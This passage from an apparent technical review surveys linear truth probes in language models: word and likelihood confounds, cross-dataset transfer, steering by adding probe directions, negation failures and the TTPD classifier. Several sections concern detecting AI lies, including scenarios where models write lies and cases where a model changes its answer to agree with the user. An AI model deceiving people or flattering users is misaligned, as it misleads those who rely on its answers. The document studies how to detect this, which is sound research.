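A probe that follows the training majority for "India" and guesses when there is a tie averages 33% on these sentences over all possible splits. The effect shrinks as the number of sentences grows. With 2,000 "India" sentences instead of 20, the average would be about 48%. Real probes combine many weak cues, so their scores usually fall less far below 50%. Garg's word-only classifiers scored 46% on the city sentences and 45% on their negations, which fits this explanation. But the confidence intervals reach 52% and 50%, so both results are also close to guessing.

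Brain-imaging researchers had already run into this problem. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four scanning sessions, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two sessions and B in the other two. The measurement depends only on order, and is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second. Across all four sessions, A and B both average 15, so balancing the order seems to have worked.

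Now suppose we train a classifier on three sessions and test it on the fourth. If A came first in the test session, the training sessions include one with A first and two with B first. A's training measurements are 10, 20 and 20, and B's are 20, 10 and 10, so the classifier learns that A gives higher values. In the test session, A is 10 and B is 20, so both predictions are wrong. The same thing happens whichever session we hold out, so the overall accuracy is 0%.

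The remedy proposed on the forum was to draw the training and test sets separately from the full collection, with replacement. A surplus of true "India" sentences in the training set then doesn't affect the makeup of the test set. However, some sentences end up in both sets: with the suggested 500 training draws from each set of 1,496 city sentences, about 28% of the test sentences would also be in training. A probe that had memorised whole sentences and was right half the time on the rest would score about 64%, so resampling removes a downward bias but may introduce an upward one.

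Görgen and colleagues prefer to balance the test set. In their example, holding out two sessions with opposite orders always gives a score of 50%. Choosing the order at random for each session gives 50% only on average. Three eighths of the possible experiments score 0%, half score 75%, and one eighth score 100%. The equivalent for the city sentences would be to put equal numbers of true and false sentences about each country in the test set. The training set would then be balanced as well, so the probe would have no misleading pattern to learn. This seems the better fix when a table has enough rows.

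The bias is reassuring for a probe that scores 99% on the city sentences, because relying on single words would have lowered its score. Weak results are harder to interpret, since a score of 55% on a small balanced set could come from a probe that learned some information about truth but lost points by also learning single words.

### Likelihood

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so a higher value means a more expected sentence. In a matched pair such as "The city of Paris is in France." and "The city of Paris is in Japan.", every token before the country is the same. If the model gave "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Japan" 0.0005 (invented numbers), the true sentence's log probability would be higher by about 7, apart from any difference at the full stop.

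True sentences should therefore be more likely than false ones. Marks and Tegmark found that truth correlated with LLaMA-2-70B's log probability for the full sentence at 0.85 for the city sentences and 0.95 for the Spanish ones. The correlation wouldn't be perfect even for a model that had learned all the facts, because a true sentence about an obscure city contains a name to which the model assigns low probability.

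Adding "not" reverses the relationship between truth and likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", "France" still fits the context better than "Japan", but it now makes the sentence false. People also seldom write that Paris is not in Japan. The correlations are −0.63 for the negated city sentences and −0.89 for the negated Spanish ones.

To see how much these numbers matter, consider a rule that calls a sentence true when its log probability is above the middle of the range. If log probabilities are bell-shaped with equal spread in the two classes, a correlation of $r$ implies that the rule is right with probability

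$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The third column of the table applies this formula, so its figures are rough estimates. The last column has Garg's word-only scores.

| Sentences | Correlation of truth with log probability | Estimated accuracy of "likely means true" | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
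| Cities | 0.85 | 95% | 46% |
| Cities with "not" | −0.63 | 21% | 45% |
| Spanish words | 0.95 | over 99% | 65% |
| Spanish words with "not" | −0.89 | 3% | 49% |

A probe could score about 95% on the city sentences and nearly 100% on the Spanish ones by reading only likelihood. Balancing the names doesn't prevent this, because likelihood, like truth, depends on how the city and country combine. So high accuracy on affirmative sentences alone is very weak evidence that a probe has found truth. If the same probe did well on both affirmative and negated sentences, likelihood alone could not explain it.

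### A control set with no facts in it

Marks and Tegmark also tested the likelihood explanation by training probes on likelihood and checking whether they could detect truth. They had LLaMA-13B generate texts of up to 100 tokens without a prompt, each ending with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. One "likely" example is the start of a market report on sweaters, ending in "outlook for", and an "unlikely" one is a programming question that stops at the word "together". The dataset, which they call "likely", has 10,000 rows and does not use true or false labels.

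Probes trained on this set were accurate on the Spanish sentences, where truth and likelihood almost coincide, but did worse than chance on sets where the two are negatively correlated. These scores have a different cause from the below-chance scores on the shuffled model. A probe that gives high scores to expected text will rank false sentences above true ones when the false ones are more expected, however the researcher splits the data. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models linearly represent information relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

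The control probe could be a poor detector of likelihood in table-made sentences, in which case its failures there would be weak evidence that truth probes read truth rather than likelihood. The "likely" texts it was trained on are unfinished scraps of web-style writing, and any surprising token is the one the probe reads. In a city sentence, the surprise comes at the country, but the probe reads the full stop after it. The most likely next token is also often a common word such as "for", so the probe may partly have learned which words are common.

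The below-chance scores partly answer this objection. A probe that had learned nothing relevant to these sentences would score around 50%. A working likelihood detector would be accurate on the Spanish sentences and give reversed answers where likelihood and truth are negatively correlated, as this probe does. It may still be a weaker detector than one trained on complete sentences, so the control shows that a likelihood direction can differ from a truth direction, but not that a probe trained on the city sentences avoids likelihood. Such a probe may well use both truth and likelihood, since both separate its training data.

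This ambiguity also affects *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), which trains difference-in-means probes on the same set in Llama-3.1-8B, using either activations or "centroids", an alternative description taken from one component of the layer. The centroid probes do better on the true/false datasets, which the paper interprets as a sign that centroids capture the process of producing a truthful statement. But these probes learned only to separate expected from unexpected endings. A better likelihood detector would show the same improvement on any dataset where true sentences are also the likely ones.

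Training on affirmative and negated sentences together is a stronger safeguard, because likelihood then predicts the wrong label in half of the data. But a probe could still succeed by reading likelihood and reversing it whenever the sentence contains "not". A weighted sum of two separate features, likelihood and the presence of "not", can't express that rule. The forum experiments found that LLaMA-2-13B's activations also contain directions for such combinations, even arbitrary ones like whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears in the sentence. A linear probe might therefore find a direction for "likely, unless negated". For city sentences, that would be hard to distinguish from truth, because a model that associates Paris with France and handles "not" correctly has more or less computed whether the sentence is true.

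Researchers who use such probes still treat the question as open. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trains probes with Marks and Tegmark's method and finds that they generalise well to other datasets. But it warns that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

Likelihood is roughly uncorrelated with truth in the number comparisons, but Garg's word-only classifiers could label them almost perfectly. The Spanish sentences contain none of the number words used in the comparisons, but likelihood predicts their labels. A probe trained on the number comparisons could not have learned to rely on likelihood, and any word clues it learned would be useless on the Spanish sentences. Transfer between these two sets is therefore more informative than a high score on either.

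## Does a probe trained on one table work on another?

A probe that scores 99% on city sentences may have learned only how strongly the model associates a city with a country. To check, researchers apply the trained weights, without refitting, to sentences from another table. Sentences about cities, Spanish vocabulary and number comparisons have almost no words in common and require different knowledge. If one direction separates true from false in all of them, it must respond to something they share, and truth is the leading candidate. Such transfer is the main evidence that a model has one truth direction rather than a separate one for each topic.

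Marks and Tegmark consider three ways a model could represent true and false statements. It might have no truth direction, only features that each match the labels in one table, such as the relative size of two numbers or the link between a Spanish word and its translation. It might represent the truth of different kinds of statement, such as comparisons and negated statements, along separate directions. Or it might have a single truth direction plus other features that agree with truth in some tables and disagree with it in others. They favour the third possibility, which would explain why probes sometimes transfer between tables and sometimes fail.

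An invented example shows how this could happen. In a true "larger than" sentence the bigger number comes first, and in a true "smaller than" sentence it comes second. Suppose going from false to true moves the activation 1 unit along a truth axis, and putting the bigger number first instead of second moves it 3 units along another axis. The difference in means between true and false sentences is then (1, 3) for "larger than" and (1, −3) for "smaller than". A probe trained on either set scores the other set's false sentences above its true ones, even though the model has a truth axis. Training on both sets gives the average, (1, 0), which is the truth axis.

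### From numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one or two sets at a time and tested them on all the others, using versions of LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Besides the sets made from tables, the tests included sentences about companies from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and the less tidy statements of CounterFact and CommonClaim.

The results for the number sentences were similar to those in the example. Garg compares the published accuracies of the difference-in-means probes with those of word-only classifiers. In the 13B model, a probe trained on "larger than" sentences got only 7% of the "smaller than" sentences right. In the 70B model, it got 55% right. The word-only classifier got 0% right because it had learned that a small second number means "true", while in the "smaller than" sentences it means "false".

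Probes trained on both number sets did far better on Spanish words. In both the 13B and 70B models, they classified 97% of the 354 Spanish sentences correctly. Word-only classifiers trained on the same number sentences scored 49%.

This result is hard to explain without something like truth, because the two number sets balance each other. Each ordered pair, such as sixty-one and seventy-four, appears in both sets, labeled "true" in one and "false" in the other. Anything that depends only on the two numbers, including which is bigger, therefore cancels in a difference-in-means probe. The probe can learn only from whether the comparison word fits the numbers. Likelihood was of little use in training. So was association, because sixty-one doesn't go with seventy-four the way Paris goes with France.

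Transfer from cities to Spanish words would be weaker evidence that a probe detects truth. "Paris" and "France" occur together in text, and so do "nariz" and "nose", so a general feature for two words that belong together would work for both. In a related comment on a 2024 forum post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, Marks said that transfer in the 13B model generally looked better among sets that test recalled facts, such as cities and Spanish words, than between those sets and the number comparisons.

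Marks also reported there that transfer improves with model size, and suggested that larger models represent more abstract features along linear directions. On this account, a small model represents only surface properties of a sentence, a medium one represents something like close association, and a large one may represent truth. The rise from 7% to 55% between the two number sets fits this account, although 55% is barely better than guessing. The trend has exceptions. For example, a probe trained on city sentences does worse on negated city sentences in the 70B model than in the 13B model.

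Marks and Tegmark subtract each dataset's average activation before applying the probe, and put the threshold at zero. These accuracies benefit from that step because every set is about half true and half false, so the threshold falls roughly midway between the two classes in the new set, wherever it was in the old one. They found that many of their training sets did not determine a threshold that works on other sets. The 97% therefore shows that the direction carries over to Spanish words, but not that the probe could judge a single Spanish sentence without a balanced batch of similar sentences to centre on, which not every user will have.

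### Changing the model's answer

A probe's direction can classify new sentences well even if the model doesn't use it to process them. Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the direction by adding it to the model's activations and checking whether the model's answers changed.

Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide where to intervene, as in the Chicago and Toronto experiment, where swapped activations mattered at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. The activations at the end of the prompt already encode the answer. When Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output step directly to them, the top tokens were "true", "True" and "TRUE", so editing these activations would amount to overwriting the answer. At the city's name, the model has not yet processed the country. They therefore intervened at the end of the statement, in the layers they had identified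 by patching (layers 7 to 13 in the original LLaMA-13B).

The prompt had the same form as in that experiment, but with Spanish statements. They added the probe's vector to the chosen activations if the last statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would give the same probe score as the average activation for true ones. Most of the vectors came from probes trained on other tables, so the experiment also tested transfer.

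To measure the effect, let $PD$ be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Write $PD^-$ and $PD^+$ for its averages over false and true statements without any intervention, and $PD^-_*$ for its average over false statements with the vector added. The normalized indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{NIE}=\frac{PD^-_*-PD^-}{PD^+-PD^-}.$$

A value of 0 means the vector had no effect. A value of 1 means the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence as it labels true ones. If $PD^-$ were −0.6, $PD^+$ were 0.6 and the intervention raised the false statements to 0.3, the effect would be 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. For true statements the formula swaps the two classes, so 1 again means a complete reversal.

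The effect can exceed 1. In the first version of the paper, the best vector for making the original LLaMA-13B judge true statements as false had an effect of 1.41. It moved the average answer from TRUE with 77% probability to FALSE with 92%.

These are the effects in LLaMA-2-13B from the final version, all on Spanish sentences:

| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
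| Cities | Difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| "Larger than" | Difference-in-means | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference-in-means | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| "Likely" (no true or false labels) | Difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The difference-in-means vector for cities is computed only from sentences about geography, yet it moves the model's true-or-false output on false Spanish translations about three quarters of the way to its output on true ones.

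Logistic regression on the same city sentences gives a vector that hardly changes the model's answer, even though adding it shifts the probe's own output completely from false to true. The scaling may be part of the reason. If a probe's direction makes an angle $\varphi$ with the difference between the true and false averages, the scaled vector is $\cos\varphi$ times as long as that difference. A logistic direction 70 degrees away would give a vector about a third as long as the difference and mostly perpendicular to it.

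Among the number vectors, the best classifier is not the best at changing answers. The vector from both number sets belongs to the kind of probe that got 97% on Spanish words, but its effects are only 0.26 and 0.53. The vector from "larger than" alone has effects of 0.71 and 0.79, although it misclassifies almost all "smaller than" sentences. Length may again be part of the explanation. In the invented example, combining the two sets shortened the vector from 3.2 to 1, which makes no difference to a classifier with its threshold at zero but weakens the effect of adding the vector. But the part that cancels when the sets are combined has to do with which number is bigger, and it isn't obvious why adding that part should make a model accept a wrong Spanish translation.

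The "likely" vector, which comes from generated text with expected or unexpected endings, is at least as hard to explain, because it changes answers far more than the logistic vector trained on true and false city sentences. The first version of the paper describes the "likely" vectors as having a much smaller effect than the corresponding truth vectors. That description fits one case in the original LLaMA-13B, where turning true statements false gave 0.60 for "likely" and 1.28 for cities. In LLaMA-2-13B, the gap is small, with the same version reporting 0.68 and 0.59 for "likely" against 0.77 and 0.81 for cities.

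The choice of test sentences probably matters, because truth and likelihood almost coincide in the affirmative Spanish sentences. A vector that made any sentence look more expected could therefore also push the model towards TRUE. Running the test on negated Spanish sentences, where the false ones tend to be the expected ones, would help to separate the two explanations. The interventions are good evidence that the model's answer depends on activations along these directions, but much weaker evidence that the feature involved is truth.

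### Newer models and other tables

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found a similar transfer from arithmetic to sentences about cities. They generated true equations such as "37 + 15 = 52." and false ones whose answers were off by at most 10, then trained a logistic probe on 700 of them. At layer 25, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 on city sentences, their negations and their conjunctions. The equations share only the full stop with the city sentences, so shared wording can't explain this result.

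How well a probe transfers depends on the layer, because the truth of an equation becomes readable later in the model than the truth of a city sentence. At layer 12, the equation probe's AUROC was only about 0.65 even on the kind of equation it was trained on. Probes trained on equations with two operations also transferred weakly to the city sentences.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested how well a probe trained on their city sentences classifies their drug and dictionary sentences. The probe sorts statements into true, false and neither, and they scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing.

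| Model | Cities | Drugs | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The city-trained probes keep between half and four fifths of their score on other tables, so they partly transfer, but much less reliably than probes in LLaMA-2 do from numbers to Spanish words. Llama3-Med42-8B, the best of these models, does no better on drugs than on definitions, even though it is a medical version of Llama 3. Errors in the drug labels limit how well any probe could do, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also inflate the scores by reporting each one at whichever layer worked best for that test.

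### Eighteen datasets in one model

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, the forum post that Marks commented on, describes a broader test of 1,440 probes, one for each combination of eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat. Each probe was trained on about 400 examples from one dataset and then tested on all 18. Five of the datasets are Marks and Tegmark's, with the city, Spanish and number sentences merged with their opposites. The other 13 contain questions or classification tasks, each with a proposed answer, on subjects from film reviews to school science.

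The post measures transfer by "recovered accuracy", the probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. Among probes from layer 13 onwards, 36% had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best, a difference-in-means probe, averaged 92.8%. It was trained on categorizing encyclopedia entries, which has little to do with most of the other tasks.

This measure can make weak transfer look good. On a two-choice dataset, guessing recovers 77% of the best probe's accuracy if that probe gets 65% right, but only about 51% if it gets 99% right. One reader asked whether the measure favoured ineffective probes, and the post's author replied that the reference accuracies had looked sensible, but did not list them. The 36% is therefore hard to interpret, although an average of 92.8% over so many datasets is well above what guessing would normally achieve.

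Most of the table-made sets were poor training data for this purpose, but the set of city sentences joined by "and" outperformed every other dataset. Marks had no firm explanation, but suggested that conjunctions might help a probe separate truth from the narrower feature of whether a fact was recalled correctly. Marks also thought merging the other sets with their opposites might have made them worse training data. In the 13B model, probes trained on city sentences alone transferred better to Spanish words than probes trained on city sentences and their negations.

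The datasets also clustered by source paper, and probes transferred better within a cluster than between clusters. Each paper uses its own prompt format, so some of the failures probably come from a change of format rather than subject.

### When the model writes the answer

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) come close to the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct questions from seven datasets: three of general knowledge, one of reading comprehension, one of biology and two of mathematical word problems. The model answered the questions, and another language model compared each answer with a reference answer. A logistic probe then used the activation at the token that ends each answer to predict whether that answer was correct.

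Probes transferred fairly well among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. Azizian and colleagues also compared the probes' weights by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most cosines were below 0.5, but the cosine between the probes for TriviaQA and NQ, both general-knowledge datasets, was above 0.7. When the researchers forced most of the weights to zero, most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their remaining weights. Probes trained on the six other tasks together still did worse than probes trained on the task being tested.

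"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for some of these figures. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. A cosine of 0.3 is far higher than that, though still low if we expect the two directions to be the same.

The probes also had to detect different things, which matters more. A false sentence such as "The city of Paris is in Japan" contradicts something the model has almost certainly learned. When Qwen gets a trivia question wrong, it may not know the right answer. If it represents its own wrong answer as true, an ideal truth probe would classify that answer as true and be marked wrong. A probe might predict correctness better by relying on signs of uncertainty or on how hard the question is. These signs could easily differ between biology and arithmetic, even in a model with one truth direction.

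The questions also lack a table's controls. Their topic, length and difficulty vary, and logistic regression can use any of these that correlates with correctness in one dataset. The choice of layer seems less important. Azizian and colleagues take their main results from the last layer, but they report similar results three quarters of the way through the model and in two other models.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. In their survey of earlier work, Azizian and colleagues list Marks and Tegmark's own experiments among the generally negative results, because probes lose accuracy on new datasets. That is reasonable if the goal is a lie detector, since a probe that gets 75% on an unrelated balanced set would be a poor one. But that accuracy is still evidence of a shared feature, because guessing would get about 50%.

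Later work on question answering also finds weak transfer, with large differences between models. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares the directions for general science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The absolute cosine similarity between directions is mostly below 0.17 and never above 0.31. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with a baseline that always chooses the more common label. In a Llama model, probes beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and by 15.2 points on others. In Gemma and Qwen, transferred probes do worse than the baseline on average.

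### General and specific directions together

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both camps are partly right, because a model can have general and topic-specific truth directions at the same time. A probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of them, so its failure on other kinds doesn't rule out a general direction. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on cases where the model changed its answer to agree with the user, but one linear probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each.

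They also argue that the ordinary cosine understates how similar two probes are. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a disagreement in the second kind has almost no effect on the scores. They therefore weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

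The cosine between two probes' weights, weighted by the covariance of the test activations, equals the correlation between the probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. The two probes give almost the same scores, so the weighted cosine is 0.98, even though the weights point in nearly opposite directions, with an ordinary cosine of −0.8. A low ordinary cosine, such as those in Azizian and colleagues' study, is therefore not enough to show that two tasks have separate truth directions.

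Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicts transfer almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This close fit isn't very surprising, because one probe in each pair was trained on the same domain as the test data and separates true from false there almost perfectly. Any probe whose scores correlate with it will therefore do well too. The result is a good reason to stop using the ordinary cosine, but it doesn't explain why some domains share a direction and others don't.

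Ying and colleagues also tried changing the model's answers with these directions. The topic-specific ones made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while the general one made it slightly less so. Similarly, in LLaMA-2-13B, the number vector from both sets changed answers less than the one from "larger than" alone. But in the first version of Marks and Tegmark's paper, adding negated sentences to the training data for the city vectors raised their effects in the same model from 0.77 and 0.81 to 0.85 and 0.95.

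## Why do these probes fail when "not" is added?

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value but leaves nearly every word in place. A probe that detects truth should therefore reverse its answer too. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes of Azaria and Mitchell's design this way in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, and most did worse than guessing.

### The negation test

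Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes, which are small neural networks, on the 60-layer model LLaMA-30b. They trained separate probes at layers 52, 56 and 60, using Azaria and Mitchell's six topics plus 10,000 sentences about capitals. Nearly all of these sentences are affirmative. They then negated sentences from two of the topics, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes on the negated sentences. The ranges below cover the three layers.

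| Topic | Affirmative sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after adding some negations to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes in the first two columns of scores were not trained on the topic being tested. Those in the last column were trained on the topic's own affirmative sentences and on negated sentences from the other topic. They still did little better than chance, even though their training covered both negation and the facts in the test. Each score is the best of ten training runs, so the scores overstate the probes' typical performance.

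Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably learned some other feature that goes with truth in the training sentences. One of their candidates is "true and contains no negation", but that doesn't fit the lowest scores very well. A probe that detected this feature would classify every negated sentence as false and score about 50%, since about half of them are false. A score of 37% suggests a feature that tends to go with falsehood in sentences containing "not".

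They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues that uses negation in training and needs no labels. CCS takes pairs made up of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and looks for a probe $p$ that minimises

$$\big(1-p(x^+)-p(x^-)\big)^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when either probability is close to 0. A truth detector meets both conditions, but so does a detector of the word "not", which can give every affirmative sentence a 1 and every negated one a 0. The probe behaved much like a detector of "not". In the last layer, its output averaged 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%. Burns and colleagues had tried to hide the grammatical form by subtracting each group's average activation and rescaling, but the same step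 didn't prevent the problem here.

### Two features that agree until "not" appears

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the scores reverse because a model may represent truth along one direction and "close association" along another. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so association and truth agree in "Paris is in France." In "Paris is not in France," the two names are just as closely associated, but the sentence is false. Likelihood behaves much like association, so it correlates negatively with truth in the negated sets.

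In this invented example, the first number in each activation is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the city is in the country and −2 if it isn't.

| Sentence | True? | Activation | Score after training on "is in" | Score after training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |
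| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |

A difference-in-means probe trained on the first two sentences has the weights (2, 4). It separates those two sentences but gets both negated sentences wrong. If we train on all four, the true sentences average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the weights are (2, 0). Association cancels because one true sentence and one false sentence have it. Training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences cancelled the relative size of two numbers in the same way.

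The invented model represents truth perfectly well throughout. The first probe fails on negations only because association moves the activation further than truth does. With the sizes swapped, so that truth contributed ±2 and association ±1, a probe trained on "is in" sentences alone would get all four right. In general, if truth contributes $\pm a$ and association $\pm b$, the probe succeeds on negations when $a$ is larger than $b$ and reverses them when $b$ is larger. The angle between the two true-minus-false differences, one for affirmative sentences and one for negated sentences, gives the balance between them:

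$$\cos = \frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}.$$

The cosine is −1 if only association separates the sentences, 1 if only truth does, and 0 if the two features are equally strong. In the Paris example, it is −0.6.

Marks and Tegmark's plots of LLaMA-2-13B fit the two-feature account. In early layers, true and false city sentences separate in one direction and their negations separate in the opposite direction. The two directions are at right angles in middle layers and line up in later ones. On this account, the directions shift because the association feature is stronger at first and the truth feature gradually overtakes it.

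The example also suggests why adding negations didn't work in the last column of Levinstein and Herrmann's results: there may have been too few of them. If a share $q$ of the training sentences is negated, the difference-in-means weights become proportional to $(a,\ (1-2q)\,b)$. With $a=1$ and $b=2$, the probe still reverses negations until $q$ passes 37.5%. In the scientific-facts test, Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated sentences to about 16,000 others, or about 3% of the total, which would reduce the weight on association by only 7%. A neural network doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, but it too could have fit the training data well without handling the negations. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what equal numbers of negated and unnegated sentences would have achieved.

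Marks and Tegmark trained probes on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Adding the negated sentences raised the probes' average accuracy on other datasets. Most of the gain was on negated sentences about Spanish words, so training with "not" in sentences about geography also helped with vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-70B, the difference-in-means vector also became better at changing the model's answers about Spanish words. Its effect rose from 0.58 to 0.81 for making the model treat false statements as true, and from 0.89 to 0.95 for the reverse. But difference-in-means probes trained on the combined city data classified poorly in that model, and Marks and Tegmark had no explanation.

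### A general direction and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the same pattern with two directions. Write $\tau = 1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, $p = 1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one, and $\mu$ for the average activation of statements on the topic. An activation is then approximately

$$x \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P .$$

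The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, along which true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". The vector $t_P$ is sensitive to polarity, with true affirmative statements on its positive side and true negated statements on its negative side.

In affirmative statements, going from false to true moves the activation along $t_G + t_P$, and in negated statements along $t_G - t_P$. Anyone with both kinds of data can therefore recover the two directions. If $t_A$ is the difference between the true and false averages for affirmative statements, and $t_N$ is the same difference for negated ones, then

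$$t_G = \tfrac14\,(t_A+t_N), \qquad t_P=\tfrac14\,(t_A-t_N).$$

With affirmative statements alone, only their sum is available, and no amount of extra data of that kind would separate them.

$t_P$ tracks the product $\tau p$, which is 1 whenever the statement would be true with any "not" removed, so it does not detect the word "not" itself. The product is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences about Japan. For city sentences, $t_P$ therefore marks exactly what Marks and Tegmark call close association. The equation describes how this second feature behaves but does not establish what it is.

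Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B, which is why their title includes the word "universal". *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports it in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. On facts held back from training, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones, meaning it usually scored false negated statements above true ones. The general direction, fitted to both kinds, reached 0.95 on the negated statements.

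The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions in this model was −0.415. If those two directions are about equally long, the formula above makes the polarity-sensitive component about 1.6 times as large as the general one. Vicidomini also applied a standard decomposition to matched true and false sentences of both polarities, without any information about which pairs contained "not". The direction along which the pairs differed most had a cosine of 0.96 with $t_P$ and only 0.16 with $t_G$. So in this model, adding negated sentences isn't enough to find the general direction if the method looks for the largest difference within pairs. The method also has to use the labels to cancel the component that reverses when a sentence is negated.

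### From two directions to a lie detector

Bürger and colleagues used the general direction to build a classifier called TTPD, for "Training of Truth and Polarity Direction". They take simple affirmative and negated statements on several topics, subtract each topic's average activation, and use least squares to find the $t_G$ and $t_P$ that bring the equation closest to the real activations. They keep $t_G$ and discard $t_P$. They then train a logistic regression to tell affirmative statements from negated ones, which gives a direction for polarity. A final logistic regression predicts whether a statement is true from its positions along $t_G$ and the polarity direction.

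The classifier includes the polarity number because "not" can shift a statement's position along $t_G$ regardless of truth. For example, true and false affirmative statements might score 5 and 3, while true and false negated ones score 2 and 0. True statements score higher within each kind, but no single threshold works for both. With the polarity number, the classifier can add 3 to every negated statement's score and set the threshold at 4. Marks and Tegmark avoid the problem by centring each dataset separately, which requires knowing in advance which statements are negated.

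The summary for the July 2024 version of *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements. The harder test used 52 scenarios from Pacchiardi and colleagues, in which the model itself writes a lie or an honest reply after some context. TTPD classified these replies with 95 ± 2% accuracy, compared with 79 ± 8% for logistic regression and 73 ± 12% for CCS. The wider variation in the other two methods matters almost as much as their lower averages, because someone training one of those probes could not count on getting a good one.

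The figure for the scenarios changed between versions. It is 82% in an abstract on the conference website and 93.8 ± 1.5% in the conference slides by Bürger and colleagues. The test is also small, and its labels rest on one person's judgement. According to the code repository for *Truth is Universal*, the first author sorted the replies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct into lies and honest answers by hand.

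How well these probes work on conversations seems to depend on where the lie comes. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, placed true and false statements in conversations and tested probes on two models with 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on plain statements worked well on short conversations that ended with the lie, but did very poorly when more conversation followed it. TTPD showed the same weakness.

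A reader of the online summary asked whether $t_G$ might be a mixture of several features, some of which could change sign in, for example, French text. Bürger replied that this could not be ruled out, though the direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and the lying scenarios. A mixture is possible because training on both polarities cancels features that flip with "not", but a feature that flips with something else and correlates with truth in both halves of the training data would stay in $t_G$.

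### Is the reversal a property of the model or of the layer?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis. They argue that the probes fail because some models don't represent truth consistently, and that better probes would not have helped. For each of six topics and eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

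| Models | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

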